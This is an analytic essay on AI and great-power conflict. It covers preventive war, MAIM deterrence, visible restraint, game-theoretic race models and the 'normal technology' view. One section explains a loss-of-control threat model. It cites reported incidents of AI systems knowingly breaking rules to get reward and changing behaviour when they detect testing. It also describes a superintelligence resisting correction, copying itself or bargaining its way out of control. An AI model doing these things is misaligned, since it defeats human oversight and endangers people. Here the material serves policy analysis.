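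To see how much risk might seem acceptable, suppose instead that the first state could keep its chances at 0.5 by sabotaging the AI project, and that the peaceful division always follows the odds. If the project were sure to succeed, sabotage would be worth any risk of nuclear war below 30 percent. If the project had a one in five chance of success, the limit would be 6 percent. Both risks are alarmingly high for a decision that a government might regard as cautious.

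Rendall and colleagues nevertheless doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They also mention that AGI might let states make binding commitments. That would remove the cause of war in Fearon's account, but it would have to arrive before the feared shift in power.

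### Miscounting, haste and nuclear forces

States can also go to war because they disagree about who would win. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Suppose Russia put its own chances at 90 percent, and each side expected losses from fighting equal to 10 percent of the value of what was in dispute. Japan would then have accepted no less than 40 percent of it and Russia would have offered no more than 20 percent, so no division would have satisfied both. Fearon explains that Japan knew its own army and Russia's weaknesses far better than the Russians did, but could not correct their mistake because they would have had no reason to believe a boast.

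AI could make such disagreements more common. Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts can count planes and missiles but not AI, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had broken into its networks. The rival could hardly reveal the breach, because the victim would then know what to repair. This route to war is more plausible than a preventive war because it doesn't depend on superintelligence or fear of the future.

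Haste is a further danger. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported five incoming American missiles. The Soviets had rushed the system into service only months before because they feared falling behind in the arms race. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he reported the alert as a false alarm. The computer had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

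Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave people like Petrov less time to think. Some governments might even let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several have promised not to, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision, and a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted to do the same. Machines might make steadier decisions than frightened officers, but they might also miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an adversary could learn to manipulate them.

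AI could threaten nuclear deterrence even if it never controls a weapon. Peace between nuclear powers depends partly on each being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. In workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held for a 2018 study, many AI specialists doubted that AI would be reliable enough by 2040 to play a large part in nuclear decisions. The nuclear strategists replied that AI could undermine deterrence if an adversary merely believed it worked. A government that believed AI could find its submarines and mobile launchers might build new weapons or plan to use existing ones early. Edward Geist, a co-author of the study, said that AI could give people "itchier trigger fingers" even while humans remained in charge.

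The strategists' reply is persuasive, but it applies to both sides. An attacker must also believe that AI has located almost all of its rival's weapons, and a leader who doubts the technology will not risk the country's survival on it. Exaggerated claims about AI are therefore more likely to cause panic in a crisis than to lead a country to deliberately try to disarm a rival.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

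In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that states will want to attack a rival's AI project, and they hope to turn this into a form of deterrence. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, so it has reason not to try. Rivals might first interfere covertly to spoil a training run. If that failed, they could move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres.

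Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is partly a forecast and partly a policy. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* stresses the forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals from racing to superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja's (2025) reply to critics, puts more weight on the policy, which is meant to make sabotage of rivals' AI projects less dangerous. States would discuss which activities would provoke which responses, let each other verify what their data centres were doing, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that they seemed to be preparing a bid for dominance.

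In terms of Fearon's example, MAIM lowers the probability that either side's project succeeds. If each side could easily sabotage the other's work, neither would expect to lose much by waiting, so neither would need to start a war. This works only if the sabotage is effective and the victim tolerates it.

Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This is a decent answer for now, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects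 became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja would therefore treat heavy protection as a warning sign of a state's intentions. But companies have good reasons to protect their models from thieves and terrorists. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands, and it is hard to build a data centre that is secure against everyone except the Chinese or American government.

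Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold and doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. He and two RAND colleagues predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the threshold, meaning that a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without people. They respond to the objection that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks by saying that most projections range from months to years. They add that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit lies.

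That comparison is too favorable to MAIM. Everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas AI takes over research gradually, inside private companies. Two governments could look at the same laboratory and honestly disagree about whether its research was fully autonomous.

Another objection is that the threat gives a determined state little reason to stop. The state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or its rivals sabotage it, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful. A state that persisted would have to spend money on protection instead of research, it might choose less risky methods, and its rivals would learn what it intended. This is reasonable, but it only supports the claim that MAIM would slow a race, while the doctrine's name implies that malfunction is assured.

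The name MAIM, short for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses that logic, because the Cold War stayed peaceful between the superpowers when striking first was futile, while MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the parallel was only meant to help explain the idea, and that MAIM resembles American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That example doesn't help their case, because Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

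The best point from defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that many criticisms of it apply to any race to superintelligence. Without MAIM, governments would still misread each other and consider sabotage. Critics therefore need an alternative that would leave governments less afraid.

### The case for visible restraint

The likely leader in AI could instead reassure the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if powerful AI made that easy. The paper presents this as being in America's own interest, since a preventive war would be very damaging even for the winner. During the Cold War, too, the United States at times shaped its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some of its ability to win.

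The promise is hard to believe because, as in Fearon's example, the state making it will soon be able to break it. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change. A president who means no harm may be out of office when the technology arrives, or may think differently once dominance is possible.

Governments usually make promises believable by accepting some loss or risk, but many of the usual ways of doing this would not work here. Spending money merely to show goodwill proves little, because an aggressive government would spend it too, having even more to gain from avoiding an early attack. A president who broke a public pledge would face criticism, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

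A deposit that the United States would lose if it attacked is more promising in theory. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest admit that this is far outside normal security policy, and that a country made enormously rich by AI might not mind losing the chips.

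AI that could not or would not help attack other states would reassure adversaries most fully, but developers don't yet know how to make their systems refuse reliably. Adversaries would also have to be sure that no secret data centre held a system without these limits, which might require intrusive tracking of computing power inside the United States.

More modest steps are available now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could demand a larger say over first strikes and covert action. Even these steps could backfire. For example, Beijing might take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

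Patell and Guest are hopeful mainly because partial reassurance can be enough. An adversary may doubt that AI can deliver decisive superiority, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would abuse it. In the earlier example, war is worth fighting if the feared outcome is more than two-thirds likely. If Beijing was certain of American superiority but put the chance of abuse at 80 percent, weak measures that together lowered its estimate to 60 percent would prevent the war. No real government calculates like this, but the reasoning is sound, and it makes restraint look much more practical than seeking a perfect guarantee.

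Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States hide, disperse and defend its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Under MAIM, these protections would look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

The two plans differ because Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, none of which would give either side a chance of absolute dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could put one country far ahead before its rivals caught up. Well-protected data centres would make everyone calmer if Mazarr is right, but would leave war as the only way to stop a rival if Hendrycks and Khoja are.

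## The view that superintelligence will remake the world, whoever builds it

People who want to win the AI race, and people who fear a war over it, usually assume that the country that builds superintelligence will control it and keep most of the benefits. Other writers doubt this. Some expect the discoveries and wealth from superintelligence to spread far beyond the country that builds it. Others expect that no government could control it, so it would hardly matter whether an American or a Chinese company had built it.

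### Abundance and rapid science

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) predicted that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years. He thought it could cure most diseases, lengthen lives, treat mental illness and speed up growth in poor countries, though sharing the gains fairly would take deliberate effort. The inventor's nationality matters little for much of this, since a cure discovered in California also works in Shanghai. But Amodei still thought it matters who builds the technology, and in the same essay he proposed an entente of democracies.

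In January 2026 he published a sequel about the dangers of the same machines. Fortune (2026) quotes his warning that a "country of geniuses" in a data centre may be the most serious national security threat in a century. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he remains optimistic, but only if AI companies and governments are candid about the risks and take them more seriously.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is more optimistic. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes a July op-ed in which he assumed that superintelligence will exist and asked who would have access to it. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay Meta published in August, he promised everyone a personal agent, a tutor and tools for inventing things. He expects this to increase the number of jobs over time.

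Zuckerberg thinks spreading superintelligence widely would also make it safe. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he reasons, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. The argument makes sense for contests where both sides use the same tool. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a vaccine can take far longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. Zuckerberg himself wants tighter controls on dangerous physical materials.

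His balance of power is hardest to keep once AI can improve itself. He accepts that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else with a fraction of the world's computing power. One percent would be enough, because 1 × 100 is more than the remaining 99. He proposes that companies give self-improvement enough computing power to stay competitive and reserve the large majority for people's own purposes. But having most of the computing power wouldn't give people most of the intelligence unless the companies quickly passed on each efficiency gain to the agents that people use.

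Zuckerberg also wants America to lead, and warns that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones race ahead. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that his essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. In a press statement printed by the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, described Meta's path as one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to arrange a pause.

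### From AGI to loss of control

Nick Bostrom set out the fearful argument in *Superintelligence* in 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made it more bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* draws on both books. The argument has four steps: AI becomes able to do AI research, it improves AI so quickly that superintelligence follows, the superintelligence has goals that its makers did not intend, and nobody can stop it.

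AI already does some of the work of AI research. Axios reported that by January 2026 it was doing 90 percent of the programming behind Anthropic's products. Deciding which experiments to run is harder than programming. If AI learned to do that too, it could set off an intelligence explosion, unless diminishing returns prevented it. The improvements could extend from algorithms to chips and the factories that make them.

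Developers cannot write a goal directly into a modern AI system. They reward behaviour that looks right, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system whose goal is to help people and one whose only goal is to get high reward will act alike until helping people no longer gets the highest reward. Rendall and colleagues cite incidents from 2026 in which AI systems knowingly broke rules to get reward. They add that frontier models can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour when they do.

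A superintelligence could harm people without hating them or being conscious. Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants whose anthill stands on land that engineers plan to flood for a hydroelectric project. Having more resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather power and resist correction. It might copy itself across the internet or persuade its operators to leave it running. Rivalry between states could also help it escape if it offered its source code to a weak government with a promise of world domination.

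None of these steps is certain. Some philosophers suggest that a sufficiently intelligent system would recognise moral truths, though it might not act on them. Experts also disagree about whether developers would notice the wrong goals in time. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. A government might still want to avoid a disaster that it doesn't think is likely.

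### A story, a statement and a threat of force

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, turned the argument into a story called *AI 2027*. In it, American officials keep developing more capable AI because they fear a catastrophic loss to China. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) describes the story's two endings. In "Slowdown", caution succeeds and AI makes life wonderful. In "Race", AI takes over the galaxy and humanity dies out, except for a few kept as pets, who sit in imitation offices and approve of everything. A story like this can show how one event might lead to another, but not how likely the events are.

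In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected AI researchers, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. This is a good objection to a ban that binds only the United States, but not to one that also binds China, so the dispute is mostly about whether China would agree to a ban and comply with it.

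Yudkowsky wants an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. In a 2023 article that *The Manhattan Trap* quotes, he wrote that to enforce it, governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium. Acting on the most fearful version of this view could therefore lead to a great-power war.

### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

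In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence would be extremely dangerous even for the country that won it. They accept two assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They don't try to show that superintelligence is near or that it would escape control.

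Rivals who understood the stakes might attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. The rivals might not know what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. The leader might keep its project secret, but a project that large would be very hard to hide. Or the rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

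A superintelligence powerful enough to give its makers a decisive advantage would also be harder to control. To overwhelm every army and every other AI system, it would have to improve extremely fast, leaving its makers little time to learn how to control it. And if it could defeat China's armed forces, it could presumably defeat America's too.

Even if the United States avoided a war and kept control of the superintelligence, the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, and could use it to stage a coup. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race meant to protect democracy from China could end it in the United States.

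This argument is strong against people who expect sudden and total dominance, but weaker against those who want a modest lead for its ordinary economic and military benefits. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue such a lead without racing to superintelligence.

Their argument also doesn't show that a government should hold back if it expects its rival to go ahead. In one of their examples, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction, they will build it.

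### A two-state race with invented numbers

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how the choice depends on the risk of disaster. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 6 from slower and safer AI. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 on average. But if either state races, there is some risk of a disaster that leaves both with −100.

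At a 2 percent risk, a state that races alone can expect 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. The other results follow in the same way:

| What the two states do | Expected result at 2% risk | Expected result at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one races | racer 7.8, other −2 | racer −1, other −10 |
| Both race | 2.9 each | −5.5 each |

At 2 percent, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 7.8 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 2.9 instead of −2 if the rival races. So both states race and get 2.9, although both would get 6 if they held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back would be worthless without enforcement.

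At a 10 percent risk, a state whose rival holds back gets 6 by also holding back and −1 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. But if the rival races, the state does better to race too, because −5.5 is better than −10. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Each state will hold back if it trusts the other enough, which here means thinking the other is at least 39 percent likely to hold back. At a 5 percent risk, that threshold would be 76 percent.

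The game changes from one type to the other when the risk of losing control reaches about 3.6 percent, a threshold low enough to matter even to sceptics. Someone who gave each of the four steps to loss of control a 60 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would put the overall risk at about 13 percent. At 40 percent per step, the overall risk would be under 3 percent, and racing would again be the better choice.

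Mutual restraint requires both governments to believe in the danger. If one puts the risk at 2 percent and the other at 10, the first will race whatever the other does, and the second will race in response. However, the example assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer raised the risk from 10 to 20 percent, the payoff would be −16 for joining the race and −10 for staying out, so a state would do better to stay out even if its rival were already racing.

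### What the published models assume

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, uses almost the same game but sets the value of mutual restraint at zero. Its game becomes a trust dilemma at a 10 percent risk of disaster if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1 percent risk if it is 99 times as bad.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), gives a general condition for when two states racing to AGI will both accelerate. Suppose being first is worth A, being second is worth B, and a careful state has a chance x of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). With A = 10, B = 0 and x = 0.2, for example, the gain is 3. If the gain is more than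 the expected loss from the added danger, both states accelerate. If it is less, both can stay careful, provided that each expects the other to.

In another version of the model, the states choose again each round until AGI arrives, and earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Caution is easier to sustain if AGI seems far off and careful development pays better until then. Careful development probably doesn't pay better at present. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", because customers want the most advanced model.

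Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states, one of which starts ahead, and assume that a racer who wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. They find cases of mutual racing, mutual restraint and the trust dilemma, as well as one in which the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. Racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly level. Restraint is easier when the loser would still be fairly well off, and when neither state can be sure who would win.

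Their formulas are surprisingly favourable to restraint. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Once it is about nine times as bad, each state would pause even if the other raced.

The thresholds are so low partly because a pause in this model, unlike a ban, still allows superintelligence to be built. When both states pause, one of them still builds it, and does so safely. A state that pauses while an equal rival races still has about an 18 percent chance of building it first. Very careful development might work like this, but a state that stopped altogether would have much more to fear from a rival that cheated.

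The 15 percent figure is also doubtful, because it comes from surveys of expert opinion, not a measurement of the danger racing adds. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, but most of the official action they cite dates from 2023 and 2024, before the White House made winning the race its policy. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

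*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic. In its first game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike make matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse and AI with the wrong goals, and no model can determine how large those dangers are.

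If trust decides the outcome, each government needs a way to check on the other. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would look different from civilian AI. The second claim now seems doubtful, because Zuckerberg plans to run self-improving AI alongside services for billions of people, and an inspector might find it very hard to tell which computers were being used for each.

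Some researchers reject the choice between racing and restraint. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to prepare for whatever happens by making its AI industry more resilient and countering its adversaries' military AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

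### A secular religion or a distraction?

Lindsay, who teaches at Georgia Tech, thinks that talk of AGI often resembles religious prophecy, in which the machine is the messiah, the faithful live forever by uploading their minds, and everyone else suffers a robot apocalypse. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) traces the same ideas to science fiction and repeats an old joke about "the rapture of the geeks". Some believers use this language seriously. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) proposes "techno-eschatology" as a new philosophy of war.

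A prediction can sound religious and still be true, so Lindsay's better argument is that people who credit AGI with unlimited and contradictory powers can use it to justify anything. Writers have used superintelligence to justify racing, sabotage and a worldwide ban. Rendall and colleagues are open to this criticism, since they quote the remark that a superintelligence would have powers humans have traditionally ascribed to gods.

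Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero. But by AGI he means a single system that exceeds people in every kind of thinking, including judgments about goals and values. The argument about loss of control requires much less, because a system that was very good at research, hacking and persuasion could be dangerous even if its judgment was poor.

Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something assumed to be beyond our present understanding. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is fair, but it shows only that superintelligence might be dangerous, and the models require an estimate of how dangerous it would be.

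Bostrom argues that power would be useful as a means to almost any purpose. Grba misses this point when he objects that nothing would lead a program designed for some fixed goal to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. He is more persuasive when he complains that Bostrom describes what a superintelligence might do in more detail than how it would come to exist.

Others worry that discussion of superintelligence draws attention away from harms AI already causes. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan contrasts an imagined catastrophe with the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm already dictates. He notes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI put its firmest obligations on developers of the largest models, and that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. The failed predictions are a good reason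 to distrust confident dates. The evidence that superintelligence distracts from present harms is weaker, because the same order dealt with civil rights and labour, and O'Sullivan doesn't show that either would have received more attention without talk of superintelligence.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the academic literature more systematically. They searched two databases in September 2024 for work on AI and existential risk, and at least two reviewers read each of the 81 papers they kept. They found many bold claims with little support, and many authors who pictured AI as a conscious, human-like rival. Few discussed the companies, infrastructure and politics that any such AI would depend on. These findings reflect badly on those papers, but Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that most of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries, which they left out.

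O'Sullivan also distrusts the motives of people who warn about superintelligence, because company leaders who describe a terrible danger can present themselves as the only ones fit to manage it. That may well be true of executives raising money to build the technology, but it doesn't explain why Hinton and Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on building it.

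## The view that AI is a general-purpose technology shaped by ordinary politics and economics

Arguments for racing to superintelligence, arguments for banning it, and many proposals for regulation all draw on the history of nuclear weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested something like the American regulator of nuclear power plants (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

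People who see AI as a general-purpose technology often compare it to electricity. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that its effects will take decades to arrive because firms, laws and institutions change slowly. Those effects could still be large, since Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal too.

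### Electricity and the bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *AGI is not a milestone* that the atomic bomb was a sensible goal for a crash programme because its explosion left no doubt that it worked, and it changed world politics almost at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. No particular test score would prove that a company had built it, and hospitals, factories and ministries would work the same way the day after the announcement as the day before.

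Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that AI has no such bottleneck, because the core techniques are well known and rival states can match the best models within months. Advanced chips are the obvious counterexample. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that countries routinely restrict chip exports to protect a lead, but doubt that this keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading. Their doubt is probably justified, since a chip shortage slows a rival's training runs but does not stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that the nuclear comparison leads people to expect too much of international controls.

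Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is better compared to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants, because a badly run plant mostly endangers the country that built it. They think careless use of AI in medicine or transport would also mostly harm the country using it, so governments have no obvious reason to compete by taking less care. But their argument leaves out military AI and foreign cyberattacks, which matter a great deal in a debate about great-power conflict.

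### Four stages at four speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects on society into stages:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
2. Companies turn it into products that do something useful.
3. People and firms start using the products and learn what they are good for.
4. Organisations, professions and laws change to take full advantage of them.

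Researchers can invent a method very quickly, but turning it into a product takes longer where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads.

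Tests can also hide failures. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in Epic's own trials but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions were partly based on the doctor's own diagnosis.

Figures on how many people use AI can also mislead, because they don't measure how much people use it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The gap remained a year later. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, report that almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day.

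The fourth stage is the slowest, and their main example is electricity. Factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The gains came when they rearranged the whole floor around the production line, which also meant training, hiring and managing people differently. This took until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened.

One objection is that electricity could not redesign a factory, whereas AI can write the software that connects it to a firm's systems and teach the staff to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the slowest steps lie outside the technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) gives the example of clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. This answer is more convincing for medicine than for software, which needs no such trials. But Narayanan estimates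 that even before AI, writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. On that estimate, a tool that did this third instantly would raise each engineer's output by half, and further gains would require AI to take over planning, testing and dealing with customers too.

### Misuse and self-improving AI

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI would change the job market slowly but thought it could become dangerous quickly. In their May 2026 essay on government intervention, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their original essay had already treated the two questions separately. An attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator, so slow adoption gives no protection against misuse. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to strengthen defences across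 society before restricting what companies may release.

The point about attackers matters for relations between states because a military hacking unit is an attacker in this sense. If a model can find flaws in another country's power grid, the model's owner can use it long before AI raises anyone's productivity.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought researchers were nowhere near building AI that could improve itself, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if such AI were built. Narayanan took the possibility more seriously in a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference. He defended the framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs, and asked his audience to suppose that a company achieved self-improvement within a year.

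Even then, he argued, much would depend on whether the company had automated the search for small improvements to a model's design or replaced the creativity of the world's AI researchers. He also distinguished between self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, and denied that achieving any one of them means achieving the others.

His team had also measured whether AI agents were becoming reliable. An agent that completes 70 percent of its tasks might succeed at the same ones every time, and then a firm can safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, which makes it useless for most unsupervised work. Across models that three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor also list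 a result from August 2026 that agents in two case studies could not yet do open-ended AI research.

### Ding on how great powers rise

The country that invents a technology doesn't always gain the most from it. Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that how widely countries use technologies that are useful almost everywhere has shaped the balance of power since the Industrial Revolution. Spreading these technologies takes decades, and depends more on a large supply of competent engineers and good links between universities and firms than on a few brilliant inventors. An older theory, the leading-sector account, holds that a country rises by dominating a few new industries early and collecting the unusually high profits.

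His case from the late nineteenth century shows how the theories differ. The United States overtook Britain as the leading economy, whereas the leading-sector account would have favored Germany, which led the world in chemicals. American science was not especially distinguished at the time, but American firms were good at carrying machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to the next, from guns to sewing machines and bicycles and eventually to cars. Colleges trained mechanical engineers in large numbers, and engineers agreed on standards for basic parts such as screw threads.

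The United States also had a huge home market, plenty of coal and millions of immigrants, so it's hard to say how much of its rise machine tools explain. And a country that loses the long economic contest can still get a dangerous military advantage from one industry, as Germany did from chemicals in the First World War. When the British navy cut off its imported nitrates, German factories made explosives using nitrogen from the air.

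Narayanan and Kapoor apply Ding's theory to AI, and care much more about which country will put AI to better use than about which builds AGI first. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies' models were at most six to 12 months behind American ones. They thought America's real advantage was its lead in digitisation, cloud computing and worker training. That may hold for offices, but factories are different, since China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

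### What drives AI policy on this view

If AI resembles earlier technologies, then familiar pressures should explain most of what governments do about it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention several in passing, and the disputes of 2025 and 2026 supply the rest:

- Investment and profit: part of the value of AI companies may rest on their promise of AGI, which gives executives a strong reason to declare that they have built it.
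- Industrial policy: governments protect and subsidise industries they consider strategic, and chip export controls are a fairly ordinary example.
- Energy: data centres need a reliable grid, which governments usually have to plan or help pay for.
- Labour: workers who fear for their jobs want protection, and Narayanan and Kapoor propose stronger safety nets and taxes on AI companies to support journalism and the arts.
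- Trade disputes: President Trump has threatened tariffs on Taiwanese chips.
- Elections: American state legislators introduced 700 bills on AI in 2024, and Narayanan expects a stronger backlash if people conclude that AI will simply take their work.
- Alliances: the AI Action Plan promotes exports of American AI to friendly countries.

The US government's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds is good evidence for this view. A government that thought a few months' lead would decide who dominates the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that would help it catch up. The decision looks much more like a trade deal. Export controls are harder to interpret, because a government would impose them whether it wanted to protect an industry or to win a race to AGI.

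Narayanan and Kapoor also observed that talk of an arms race had not obviously slowed regulation in either the United States or China, or led either to adopt AI recklessly. But they wrote this in April 2025, a few months before the White House titled its AI policy "Winning the Race". If officials act on that slogan, it will help shape AI policy even if the theory behind it is mistaken.

### Fearon on nuclear deterrence

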